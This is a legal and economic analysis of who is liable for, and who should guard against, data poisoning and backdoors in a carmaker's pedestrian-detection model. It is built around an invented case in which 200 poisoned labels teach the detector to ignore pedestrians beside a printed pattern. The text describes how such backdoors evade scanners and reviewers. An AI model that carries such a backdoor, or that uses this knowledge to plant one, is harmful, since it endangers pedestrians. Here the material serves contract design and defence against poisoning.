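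Once the pedestrian has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The law firm Freshfields expects that these orders could cover source code, algorithms, and training and validation data. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the pedestrian has shown that a defect is likely. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of such complexity. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

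A defendant can disclose only the evidence it has, so a carmaker that never obtained the history of label changes cannot hand it over. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. Companies could benefit from keeping few records, although a court may then more readily accept that the pedestrian cannot prove the defect directly.

Freshfields also argues that the EU AI Act's rules on training-data quality can help a court decide whether a product is defective. The argument is weaker for cars, because the Act leaves most vehicle requirements to type-approval law.

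### Which companies can the pedestrian claim from?

The carmaker is liable for the whole car, including a defective component that it installed or agreed to. The tier-one supplier is liable as the maker of the defective camera unit. The pedestrian can claim the full amount from either company (joint and several liability). If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer is liable too.

The position of the other companies is less certain. This table shows the likely result for each one in the invented example.

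| Company | Liable without proof of carelessness? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | Yes | It made the car |
| Tier-one supplier | Yes | It made the camera unit |
| Model provider | Possibly | Its network is software, but an exemption may apply |
| Data vendor | Probably not | Images are information and stay outside the car |
| Annotation contractor | Probably not | Labelling is a service |
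| Subcontractor | Probably not | Labelling is a service |

The Directive excludes information from the definition of a product, and its examples include the content of media files. A folder of road photographs fits that description. In the 2021 *Krone* case, the EU Court of Justice similarly held that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt.

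A claimant might do better by calling the dataset a component. The definition of a component includes raw materials and intangible items "integrated into, or inter-connected with," a product. According to the explanatory notes to the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the maker of a component can be liable even if the component is not itself a product. This point is aimed mainly at digital services. A claimant could compare training images to flour, which a baker also transforms beyond recognition, but flour ends up in the bread, while the images never enter the car. No court has ruled on this because the new rules do not yet apply.

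Other countries may assign liability differently. *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, a 2026 working paper, suggests that data providers and model developers could both be "manufacturers" under Indian law because they help create the AI product.

The Directive does not apply to services as such, but it covers a "related service", a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. A trained detector works without its annotators, so labelling doesn't seem to qualify.

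The pedestrian could still sue the annotation contractor under national law, but would normally have to prove carelessness. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and Council, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

### Is an open model exempt?

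The Directive exempts free and open-source software only if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a vision network for research would probably be exempt. A company would not be exempt if it charged for its network, or if it supplied the network in exchange for personal data that it used for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility.

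A company that gives away a network to attract customers to its paid cloud service is a harder case, because supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge. Some networks that people call open have licences that restrict their use, so they may not meet the Directive's description of open-source software, which users can freely use, modify and redistribute.

If the exemption applies, the companies that build the network into a commercial product remain liable for its defects. The tier-one in the invented example would then be liable to the pedestrian for a backdoor that the model provider let in.

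A provider that is not exempt might still argue that its model's output is only information. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* discusses whether AI companies could use the *Krone* judgment to make this argument. It points out that *Krone* concerned a product, not a component, and that a model might count as a related service.

The provider could also argue that the defect arose during fine-tuning, but it would have to prove that the defect probably did not exist when it released the network. A dormant backdoor complicates this defence, because the released network behaves normally but already contains the cause of the later failure.

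### What if an attacker caused the defect, or nobody could have found it?

A company's liability is not reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the harm. In the invented example, the pedestrian can claim the full amount from the carmaker even if one person deleted the boxes around pedestrians and another put up the pattern. The carmaker can pursue the attackers if it can identify them and they have any money.

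A company has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a tier-one cannot defend itself by saying it had never heard of backdoor scanners. The defence looks weak for the 200 images, since a reviewer examining all of them could have noticed the missing boxes. It is stronger for a backdoor that leaves the labels correct and that no known scanner can find. A scan that found nothing would not be enough to prove the defence, because another method might have found the backdoor.

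Because scanners improve, the date used to judge whether a fault was discoverable matters. The Bundesregierung explains in its notes that the relevant time is when the product left the manufacturer's control, and that a manufacturer able to send updates is still in control. Such a manufacturer needs to keep following the science and correct faults that become discoverable. A carmaker relying on the defence might therefore have to rescan old detectors when a better scanner appears.

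Countries can also limit the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's review of national legislation, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market. The period extends to 25 years when an injury takes a long time to appear, but it stays at ten years when only the defect does. If the printed pattern first caused a collision in a car's eleventh year, the pedestrian would have no claim under the Directive, unless a substantial modification had restarted the period.

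### How does US law differ?

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. Most states make commercial sellers of defective products liable without proof of carelessness. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* describes this "chain-of-distribution" liability as covering everyone who helped the product reach the consumer. That description is too broad for a labelling firm, because strict liability generally applies to products, not services. The pedestrian would more likely have to sue the firm for negligence and show that it owed a duty of reasonable care, breached that duty and caused the injury.

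US courts also distinguish between manufacturing and design defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and the manufacturer is liable for it even if production was careful. For a design defect, the injured person often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A backdoor could fit either category. It resembles a manufacturing defect because nobody at the carmaker intended the detector to ignore pedestrians beside a certain pattern, and a design defect because every copy of the detector has the same fault.

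An attacker's involvement can help a US defendant more than a European one. The defendant may argue that an unforeseeable crime broke the causal link, though the many published studies of poisoning make such an attack easier to foresee. Many US states have also restricted joint liability, so a company may owe only its own share of the damages.

### Recovering the money from a supplier

A company that has compensated the pedestrian can seek repayment from others that are liable under the Directive. National law determines how they divide the cost. Under the German bill, the division depends mostly on which of them was the main cause of the harm, unless other rules or an agreement apply.

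The tier-one cannot use this right against a data vendor or annotation contractor that was never liable under the Directive, and needs a contract or negligence claim instead. The Directive also lets a small software company and its customer agree that the customer will not seek repayment. A tier-one that buys a network from a ten-person start-up on those terms would have to bear the loss itself, although the start-up would remain liable to the pedestrian.

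Four kinds of contract term largely decide what a company can recover.

| Term | What it does | Possible weakness in a poisoning case |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Promises that goods or work meet a description | The description may cover only average quality |
| Indemnity | Promises to repay certain losses | It may omit recalls, or the supplier may be unable to pay |
| Liability cap | Sets the most a company must pay | The cap may be far below the loss |
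| "As is" clause | Removes promises about quality | The buyer bears the risk of hidden faults |

The annotation contractor in the invented example kept its promise about the label error rate despite the 200 poisoned labels, so the tier-one supplier has no claim under that promise.

*Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, by the UK law firm Penningtons, recommends asking AI suppliers for warranties of data integrity, audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents, and an explicit division of liability.

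A data-integrity warranty could state that nobody has altered the images or labels except through recorded and authorised steps. If an annotator secretly deleted boxes, that statement would be false however low the overall error rate was. The warranty would be less useful against an annotator who followed the normal process but never drew the boxes, so it would also need to cover deliberately false labels.

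An indemnity needs equally careful wording. A promise to repay "claims by injured persons" would cover the pedestrian's compensation but not the cost of updating 300,000 cars. If the tier-one has given the carmaker a broad indemnity but received only a narrow one from the contractor, the tier-one bears the difference.

### What do public licences promise?

Free datasets and models usually come with almost no warranties. The Apache License 2.0, a common licence for software and models, provides the work "as is" and makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". A tier-one supplier that downloads a network under this licence is therefore responsible for deciding whether it is fit for a car.

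Public data comes on similar terms. The labels of COCO, a widely used collection of photographs for training object detectors, are under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence. It disclaims any warranty about "latent or other defects" and about errors "whether or not known or discoverable", which seems to cover a hidden backdoor.

In 2024, attackers tampered with object detectors made by Ultralytics. The company offers them under either a paid enterprise licence or an open-source licence, AGPL-3.0. Under AGPL-3.0, the user bears the "entire risk as to the quality and performance" of the program.

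These terms apply between the licensor and the user, and they cannot take away the pedestrian's rights under the Directive, because a contract cannot limit liability to the injured person. National law may also override them between companies. Apache's limit on damages makes an exception where the law requires one, such as for deliberate and grossly negligent acts. German law, for instance, doesn't allow a company to exclude liability in advance for its own intentional wrongdoing. A provider that planted a backdoor could not rely on such a clause, but the tier-one would have to prove that the provider planted it.

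A tier-one can sometimes pay for more protection. The Apache licence allows anyone who redistributes the work to charge for a warranty or indemnity, so the tier-one could get the same network from a company that accepts some liability for it, if one exists.

### What if nobody can show where the poison entered?

A warranty or negligence claim against a supplier usually fails if the buyer cannot show that this supplier was the source of the problem. Suppose the tier-one's investigation produces these estimates (all invented):

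| Possible source | Probability |
|---|---|
| Labelling subcontractor | 40% |
| Data vendor | 35% |
| Tier-one's own staff | 25% |

English and American civil courts generally require proof that a fact is more likely than not, and German courts generally require a higher degree of conviction. None of the three possible sources reaches a probability of 50 per cent, so a claim against the contractor or the vendor would fail even though one of the three was certainly the source. The tier-one or the carmaker that had already paid the pedestrian would bear the loss.

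The Directive's presumptions help an injured person prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, but not a tier-one supplier trying to prove which of its own suppliers was the source of the defect. They also don't apply to a recall in which nobody was hurt.

Some legal systems relax the rule when several people acted wrongfully and one of them must have caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him in the eye. The court made each of the two prove that he was not responsible. German law has a similar exception.

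A tier-one would struggle to use this rule against its suppliers because it would have to show that each of them had been careless, and a data vendor that guarded its files well was not careless. Unlike the injured hunter, the tier-one is also a possible source of the poisoning.

An indemnity can avoid the need to prove who poisoned the labels if it covers any loss from poisoned labels in a given delivery, whoever changed them. A contractor has good reason to refuse it, because it would be paying for attacks on the tier-one's own servers. Under a narrower indemnity for poison "introduced by the contractor", the tier-one would again have to prove that the contractor introduced it.

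Better records could change the estimates. If the tier-one hashed each file on arrival and the poisoned labels match those hashes, its own later processes can be ruled out as the source. If nothing else changes, the probabilities for the subcontractor and vendor then rise to 53 and 47 per cent. The claim against the subcontractor might now just succeed in an English court, even though the vendor is almost as likely to be the source. A log of who drew and deleted each box would be much stronger evidence.

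### Is a signed interface agreement evidence of carelessness?

A development interface agreement (DIA) or cybersecurity interface agreement (CIA) makes little difference to the pedestrian's claim under the Directive, because the carmaker and tier-one supplier are liable however careful they were. The agreement matters more in a negligence case or a dispute between the companies.

Suppose the cybersecurity interface agreement (CIA) makes the tier-one supplier responsible for scanning the final detector, and the supplier skips the scan. The carmaker has good evidence that the supplier neglected a task it had accepted, but the carmaker must still show that the scan would probably have found the backdoor. If the agreed scanner could not detect that type of trigger, skipping the scan may not have caused the loss.

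If the agreement doesn't mention backdoors, the tier-one can argue that it never agreed to check for them. The carmaker can answer that a reasonable supplier would have scanned the detector anyway, and point to published security guidance. Courts often treat industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, but rarely as conclusive evidence, so a court could still find that a tier-one was careless even if it completed every row of its DIA.

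If the companies never defined the letter A in the responsibility matrix, they may dispute what it means. They may also disagree about whether the interface agreement is part of their contract.

Neither agreement proves what the labelling subcontractor promised, because the subcontractor signed neither. The agreements could also count against the companies that signed them. If those companies divided up every test of the camera but assigned nobody to check the labels, a court might conclude that both had overlooked a risk.

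A supplier can sometimes use the CIA in its own defence. Under the European Parliament and Council's Directive, a component maker is not liable if the finished product's defect results from that product's design or from its manufacturer's instructions. If the carmaker insisted on a particular pretrained network, a CIA that records the instruction would support the tier-one supplier's case.

Informal messages may be more revealing than the signed agreement. Reed Smith warns that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries, so courts may be able to order companies to disclose them. An email to an in-house lawyer about skipping a backdoor scan to save a week could therefore become evidence.

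### Why might a contractor have no financial reason to vet?

Even with perfect proof, a liability cap can mean that the company best placed to prevent poisoning has little to lose from it. In an invented example, an annotation contractor earns a fee of 500,000 euros, and its liability is capped at the same amount. Vetting its annotators would cost 100,000 euros and reduce the chance of a 40-million-euro recall from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

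| | Without vetting | With vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a recall | 1% | 0.4% |
| Expected cost of the recall | €400,000 | €160,000 |
| Contractor's expected payment under the cap | €5,000 | €2,000 |
| Cost of vetting | €0 | €100,000 |

Vetting costs 100,000 euros and reduces the expected recall cost by 240,000, so the companies together gain 140,000. But it reduces the contractor's own expected payment by only 3,000 euros, so the contractor loses 97,000 if it has to pay for the vetting itself.

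Liability alone would make vetting worthwhile only if the cap were at least 16.7 million euros (100,000 ÷ 0.006), more than 33 times the fee. If the tier-one could prove the source of the poison only half the time, the necessary cap would double to 33.3 million. A small labelling company probably couldn't pay either amount. Removing the cap would not help much if the company had only a million euros in assets, because it would go bankrupt before paying more than that.

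The contractor may have other reasons to vet, such as protecting its reputation, winning the next contract or avoiding prosecution. The calculation also leaves out compensation for injured people. But a contractor competing on price may find it hard to spend a fifth of its fee on a precaution that mainly benefits other companies.

The tier-one could pay for the vetting instead. If it bears the remaining 39.5 million euros of a recall, vetting reduces its expected loss by 237,000 euros, well over the cost. If the tier-one's liability to the carmaker is also capped, at 5 million euros, and it can recover 500,000 of that from the contractor, its expected saving falls to 27,000 euros. The carmaker then has the most to gain, with an expected saving of 210,000 euros, but it has no contract with the contractor and may not know who employs the annotators.

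## How could an agreement assign the missing duties?

An annotation contractor whose contract caps its liability at its fee has little reason to pay for vetting. An agreement that assigns the missing duties therefore has to name a company for each duty and give that company a reason to do the work.

### Which company should get a duty?

An agreement could give each duty to the company that controls the relevant step. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a law firm's advice on contracts for work produced with AI, recommends this approach. The vendor answers for meeting the specification and passing the agreed tests. The customer answers for the data and instructions it supplies and for any changes it makes after delivery. In the invented example, the subcontractor would vet the annotators and the tier-one supplier would scan the detector. If the carmaker had contributed its own road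 images, it would answer for those.

Another rule comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In his book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the main purpose of accident law is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (Posner, 2005) explains that this means finding the "cheapest cost avoider" and making that party legally responsible.

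The two rules often pick the same company, but not always.

| Duty | Company in control | Cheapest avoider | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet the annotators | Subcontractor | Subcontractor | It may lack the money or the motive |
| Inspect images and labels for triggers | Tier-one | Annotation contractor | The contractor would be checking its own staff |
| Scan the pretrained network | Tier-one, once it has the file | Model provider, once for all buyers | The provider has promised nothing |
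| Guard the network's original training data | Model provider | Model provider | The provider has promised nothing |

Assigning inspection to whoever can do it with the least work can go wrong. Annotators already open every image, so the contractor could ask them to flag any pattern that keeps appearing beside pedestrians. At one extra second per image, this would take about 280 hours for a million images, while a separate inspection of 300,000 images by the tier-one would take more than 800 hours. But an annotator who planted the poison could leave it unflagged.

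Posner considers the search for the cheapest avoider a useful simplification, but criticises Calabresi for condemning existing negligence law without studying how it worked in practice. Car companies would have a similar problem, since they have few figures on how much poisoning a given precaution prevents. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) offer a more practical version, asking which party is best placed to compare the costs of an accident with the costs of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. That favours giving the duty to the tier-one rather than to a subcontractor that doesn't know its labels affect braking.

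The last rule gives the carmaker any duty the agreement leaves unassigned, so every duty would have an owner. The carmaker already answers to the approval authority and to an injured pedestrian. It cannot protect a model provider's training images, but it can refuse to accept a detector built on them. But suppliers may leave more duties unassigned if they know the carmaker will take them on.

An agreement could sensibly assign each missing duty to the company that controls the relevant data or model. If several companies share control, the duty would go to the one that can carry it out at the lowest cost, and if neither control nor cost settles the choice, to the carmaker. A different company should check the work.

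### Why sharing the loss is not enough

An agreement to split the cost of any recall can leave each company with too little reason to prevent one. Suppose the chance of a 40-million-euro recall is 4 per cent, and each of five companies can take a precaution that costs 100,000 euros and lowers the chance by 0.6 percentage points. Each precaution reduces the expected loss by 240,000 euros, so all five are worth taking. But a company that bears a fifth of the loss saves only 48,000 euros by spending 100,000. It would have to bear about 42 per cent of the loss to break even. Five such shares add up to 208 per cent, so no way of splitting the loss would make the precaution worthwhile for all five companies.

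The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams in which nobody can see how much effort each member makes, only what the team produces. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the argument in steps. Let x be the value the team produces, aᵢ the effort of member i, and vᵢ(aᵢ) what that effort costs the member. The team as a whole does best when each member's last bit of effort adds as much value as it costs:

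∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Under a sharing agreement, member i receives sᵢ(x), and therefore chooses the effort at which

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Both equations hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, which means that each member gains or loses the full amount of any change in the total. But the shares must add up to x, so their rates of change add up to 1. With two or more members, they cannot all equal 1.

This short argument covers only smooth sharing rules, and Border gives a longer proof for other rules. When the total falls slightly, nobody can tell who put in less effort. The rule must therefore punish every member enough to deter slacking, and these punishments add up to more than the loss to be shared.

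Holmstrom's remedy is to have a principal run a scheme in which payments need not add up to the team's output. In Border's example, each member gets a fixed sum if the team meets its target and nothing otherwise. A supply chain could imitate this by having each company leave a deposit with an outsider, who would keep all the deposits after a recall. With the figures above, each deposit would have to be at least 16.7 million euros, which a small labelling company could no more afford than a liability cap of that size. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, also showed that the remedy does not generally work when team members dislike risk, as a company that one penalty could bankrupt surely would.

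Making each company's effort visible is more practical. If the subcontractor has to hand over a record of its checks, its customer can pay for the vetting separately and withhold the payment if the record doesn't arrive, which makes the deposit unnecessary. The matrix below therefore has a column for evidence.

### A matrix for five companies

Five of the six companies in the invented example can sign an agreement. The model provider offers only its standard licence, so it has no column in the matrix, and another company must take responsibility for its network. The matrix covers the eight unassigned duties and the two that the existing agreements cover only partly. It splits record-keeping for images into two rows so that each has a single responsible company, and it has a final row for any duty not listed elsewhere.

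| Duty | Carmaker | Tier-one | Data vendor | Annotation contractor | Subcontractor | Evidence from the responsible company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vet the annotators | – | I | – | A | R | Cleared staff by code number, with the checks made |
| Limit and log each annotator's access | – | I | – | A | R | Every label change, with account and time |
| Name every company that labels images | I | A | – | R | S | List of companies and sites, updated before any change |
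| Record the images' origin up to delivery | – | A | R | – | – | Signed list of files, sources and hashes |
| Record changes to images and labels after delivery | A | R | – | S | S | Hashes on arrival and for each later version |
| Answer for the pretrained network's original training data | A | R | – | – | – | What the provider discloses, and the reasons for accepting it |
| Inspect images and labels for triggers | A | R | S | S | – | Sample size, instructions to reviewers, findings |
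| Scan the pretrained network on arrival | A | R | – | – | – | File hash, scanner version, result |
| Scan the detector after its last round of training | A | R | – | – | – | The same, plus an outside examiner's result |
| Analyse poisoning as a threat | A | R | S | S | S | Threat analysis covering data, labels and training |
| Keep a register of suspicions | R | S | S | S | S | Time of each report and of each warning sent |
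| Decide about any duty not listed | R | S | – | – | – | Written decision before each release |

R means the company does the work and answers for it to the other signatories. A means the company examines the evidence and can reject it. S means it provides facts or help, and I means it receives the result. The agreement should include these definitions because companies easily misread A.

The tier-one is responsible for six of the twelve rows because it has the images, the labels and both networks. The threat analysis in the matrix covers only development, so the carmaker still analyses threats to the vehicle. Nobody in the matrix approves the carmaker's two rows, but the carmaker could ask an independent assessor to approve them.

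Each row has only one R. In its March 2021 matrix, VDA put both customer and supplier in the "responsible" column for many activities, including the threat analysis, and relied on notes to separate their work. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, give a theoretical reason to avoid sharing responsibility. In their model, a manager sees only whether a team has failed and does not want to punish an innocent member. When everyone is responsible, the manager cannot tell whom to blame, so nobody has a reason to take charge. Naming one person solves the problem, but only if the manager cannot blame the others.

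That condition is hard to meet in a supply chain, because an injured pedestrian can claim from both the carmaker and the tier-one supplier, however the two divide responsibilities in their matrix. The companies can still agree that, among themselves, only the company marked R in a row pays for a failure in that row.

The carmaker and tier-one can make this a joint safety and security matrix by attaching the same table to both their development interface agreement (DIA) and their cybersecurity interface agreement (CIA), and by naming a safety contact and a security contact for every row. The data vendor and the labelling companies can attach it to their commercial contracts.

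### Passing duties down to subcontractors

A flow-down clause obliges a supplier to put a duty into its contracts with its own suppliers. The annotation contractor's clause could require it to give notice before hiring a subcontractor, copy the vetting and access rows into the subcontract, and send the tier-one the signed page. If the subcontractor refuses to sign, the contractor has to do the labelling itself or find another company. The contractor should stay answerable to the tier-one for the subcontractor's failures; otherwise it could escape a duty by outsourcing the work. Penningtons recommends checking how a supplier governs its subcontractors before signing, when the customer can still choose someone else.

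*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two ways of passing information along an AI supply chain. The company that sells the finished system can make an agreement with every supplier, or each supplier can pass information to its direct customer. Schnurr prefers the second, because the seller may not know every supplier and the companies already have contracts with their direct suppliers and customers.

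Sending evidence only to the direct customer works well for routine records, but it lets any company along the way hold back a suspicion of poisoning. The agreement can therefore keep this route for most evidence and require suppliers to also send the list of labelling companies and all suspicions directly to the carmaker.

### Audits and records

The audit clause should extend the tier-one's right of access to include the subcontractor's office. It should also cover the access logs and label history and let the auditor choose which images to trace, because an auditor who can see only written procedures cannot tell whether anyone follows them. The carmaker could rely on the tier-one's audit or send an outside auditor.

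The companies need to list which records to keep: the images, every version of the labels, the training settings and code, the saved checkpoints, and the final weights. Ten years after production ends is a reasonable minimum, because Regulation 155 uses that period for approval documents. For a camera unit in production from 2027 to 2034, the tier-one would keep the records until 2044. A million images of five megabytes each take up five terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. Storage is therefore a minor cost, but keeping old training software working is harder.

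Other terms in the same contract can defeat a retention clause. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require the supplier to destroy the customer's datasets on request, unless an annex provides otherwise. A data vendor's licence or privacy law may also require deletion. In that case, the tier-one can at least keep the hashes and, where the law allows, the label history. A copy held by an independent custodian would protect the records if a supplier went out of business.

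### Reporting a suspicion

Companies could agree to report a suspicion within 24 hours and to send the first facts within 72. If each company used its full 24 hours before telling the next one, a warning from the subcontractor would take three days to reach the carmaker, compared with one day if the subcontractor told the carmaker directly.

The agreement has to define a suspicion loosely enough that people don't wait for proof before reporting it. For example, several unexplained label errors that involve the same object, account or delivery should qualify, and nobody should have to decide first whether carelessness or sabotage caused them. The agreement should also protect a company that raises a false alarm in good faith, since a subcontractor that expects to lose the contract for reporting will keep quiet.

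Schnurr distinguishes between information that a supplier sends without being asked ("push") and information that a customer requests ("pull"). Suspicions and new subcontractors belong under push, because the customer wouldn't know to ask about them. The label history of a particular image belongs under pull. Schnurr also suggests that suppliers report serious incidents in other systems that use the same input. A data vendor with that duty would have to warn the tier-one if another customer found poison in the same images.

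### Material that has no supplier

Someone must answer for a public dataset or a downloaded network even though its maker has signed no agreement. The simplest rule is that the company that brings the material into the project is responsible for it. In the invented example, that is the tier-one. If the carmaker insisted on a particular network, the carmaker should be responsible for it.

The European Commission's model clauses similarly make the supplier responsible for governing all datasets used in development, including third-party ones. The owner cannot protect images it has never seen, but it can record where it got the network, scan it, watch for public warnings and replace it if necessary. A tier-one that has to do all this may decide that a paid network with better documentation is cheaper.

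### What can a bill of materials or a signature prove?

A bill of materials for AI lists the datasets, models and software that went into a system. Two common formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. CoSAI wants the record of training data to also cover validation and fine-tuning data and to include statistics on the contents. It also recommends protecting the record of how much each source contributed to training, and documenting the origin and dependencies of any pretrained components.

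To sign a dataset, the data vendor lists the hashes of its files and signs the list with a private key. The tier-one uses the matching public key to check the signature, then recomputes the hashes.

The 200 poisoned images would pass this check if they were in the dataset when the vendor signed it, because a signature confirms the dataset's origin and integrity but not that its contents are harmless.

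| Statement | What a signed record can show |
|---|---|
| These are the files the vendor delivered | Yes, if nobody stole the vendor's key |
| Nobody changed the labels after the contractor signed them | Yes, on the same condition |
| The subcontractor labelled this image | Only that the signer stated it |
| The tier-one trained the detector on these files alone | Only that the signer stated it |
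| The annotators labelled honestly | No |
| The network has no backdoor | No |

Signatures are still useful as contractual evidence. Suppose the data vendor signs the images, the subcontractor signs the labels and the tier-one signs each version it trains on. The signed versions help narrow down where false labels entered, as the hashes recorded on arrival do, and a company cannot easily deny having delivered a version it signed. A signed statement about which company did the labelling also gives the customer a clear claim if the statement is false.

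### Existing models

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act is the closest legal model for such an agreement. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers to specify in writing the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. High-risk systems include many safety components. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, covers anyone who supplies an "AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" for the high-risk system. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added "AI model" in July.

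Labelling is plausibly a service under this rule. The article does not name datasets, but Schnurr treats data suppliers as covered and proposes that they describe the data, their quality checks and any known gaps or biases. The proposed list for data does not cover who could alter the labels, though a separate list covers vulnerabilities and security safeguards. Suppliers that publish tools or components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless they publish a general-purpose AI model. It is unclear whether a vision network that anyone can download is general enough to count as one.

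For cars, Article 25(4) can serve only as a model, because the amended Act applies just a few of its articles to AI in products under vehicle type-approval law, and Article 25 is not one of them. Under the European Commission's *Article 109*, future technical rules for vehicles must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include data governance and cybersecurity. The duty to make a written agreement is in a different section of the Act from those requirements, so the vehicle rules do not have to take it into account.

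The Commission's model clauses offer more detailed wording. They require the supplier to manage the origin, annotation and labelling of its data, to hand over documentation that lets the customer or a third party assess the system, and to correct any breach immediately. The data rules also apply to data used later in the contract, which would suit a detector that the tier-one keeps retraining. But the clauses assume that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the datasets, and a tier-one that downloaded its network does not have that access.

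The Commission wrote the clauses for public bodies and describes them as a working document, not an official position. Slaughter and May, in *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, considers them a helpful reference for private buyers too. Sanchez-Graells argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the 2025 update was minor and that its commentary explains little about how to put the clauses into practice.

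ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is broader and less specific. According to Aviso Consultancy's *Allocating responsibilities*, the standard's guidance is that an organisation should document all the parties in an AI system's life cycle and determine their responsibilities. Cyberday's *A.10.3* describes a control under which the organisation checks that what it buys fits its own standards for responsible AI. NIST, comparing the standard with its own risk framework, links the guidance on responsibilities to contingency plans for failures in third-party data. A tier-one supplier could use the standard to justify drawing up a responsibility matrix, but would still have to decide who vets the annotators.

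| Model | Most useful part | Limit for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Written duty to provide information and technical access | Does not apply to vehicles |
| European Commission's model clauses | Wording on data origin, labelling and correction | Assume full access to the data |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documenting every party and its responsibilities | Leaves the division of work to the organisation |

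### Objections

The obvious objection is cost. In the invented example, vetting costs 100,000 euros, and inspecting 300,000 images costs about 33,000 euros at 40 euros an hour. The total, about 133,000 euros, is less than the 240,000 euros that vetting alone takes off the expected cost of a recall. The real figures could be much worse, especially for a labelling company that has to host a separate audit for each customer. To reduce that cost, several customers could accept the same audit. Oka and Vinzenz (2026), in *Collaborative Cybersecurity in a Shifting Automotive Supply Chain*, propose a "pre-competitive" framework for security, in which companies cooperate on work they don't use to compete with each other.

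Small contractors may not be able to meet the terms at any price. A ten-person labelling office has no security department, and a large customer's standard contract may require insurance that the office cannot buy. The customer can do some of the work instead, for example by hosting the labelling software so that access limits and logs are automatic. It can also limit the contractor's extra liability to false records and missed reports, which the contractor can control. Morgan Lewis suggests separate caps for specific risks, which would allow this. If the terms are still too strict, good suppliers may refuse the work. Schnurr similarly warns that suppliers may withhold their products if they find the AI Act's duty to share information uncertain or excessive.

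Suppliers will also object that the evidence reveals trade secrets, but much of it need not. A list of hashes does not show what is in the images, and code numbers can replace annotators' names. For more sensitive material, Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party verify the information and keep it confidential. Schnurr would also let suppliers refuse requests that go beyond what the customer needs, and would allow wider requests about inputs that affect the system's risk more. Labels for a pedestrian detector affect it greatly. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared. Large suppliers like them would benefit from limits on requests, but the limits are still reasonable.

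The most serious objection is that the companies could complete every row and still miss the backdoor. A hostile subcontractor can fill in the forms as convincingly as an honest one, and scanners and reviewers miss some kinds of trigger. In that case, the records would help mainly after someone discovered the poisoning.

The tier-one can reduce this problem by testing the checks. It could secretly add 200 marked test images, each with a printed pattern and a missing pedestrian box, to the images its reviewers inspect. If the reviewers flag 160, they recognise about 80 per cent of such images, and inspecting roughly 19,000 of the million images would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 200 similar poisoned images. If they flag only ten, they would need to inspect about 300,000 for the same chance. The tier-one could put the result in the matrix as evidence and pay a bonus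 for a high score. It would have to remove every test image before training to avoid poisoning its own detector. The score applies only to the kinds of trigger that the tier-one included in the test.
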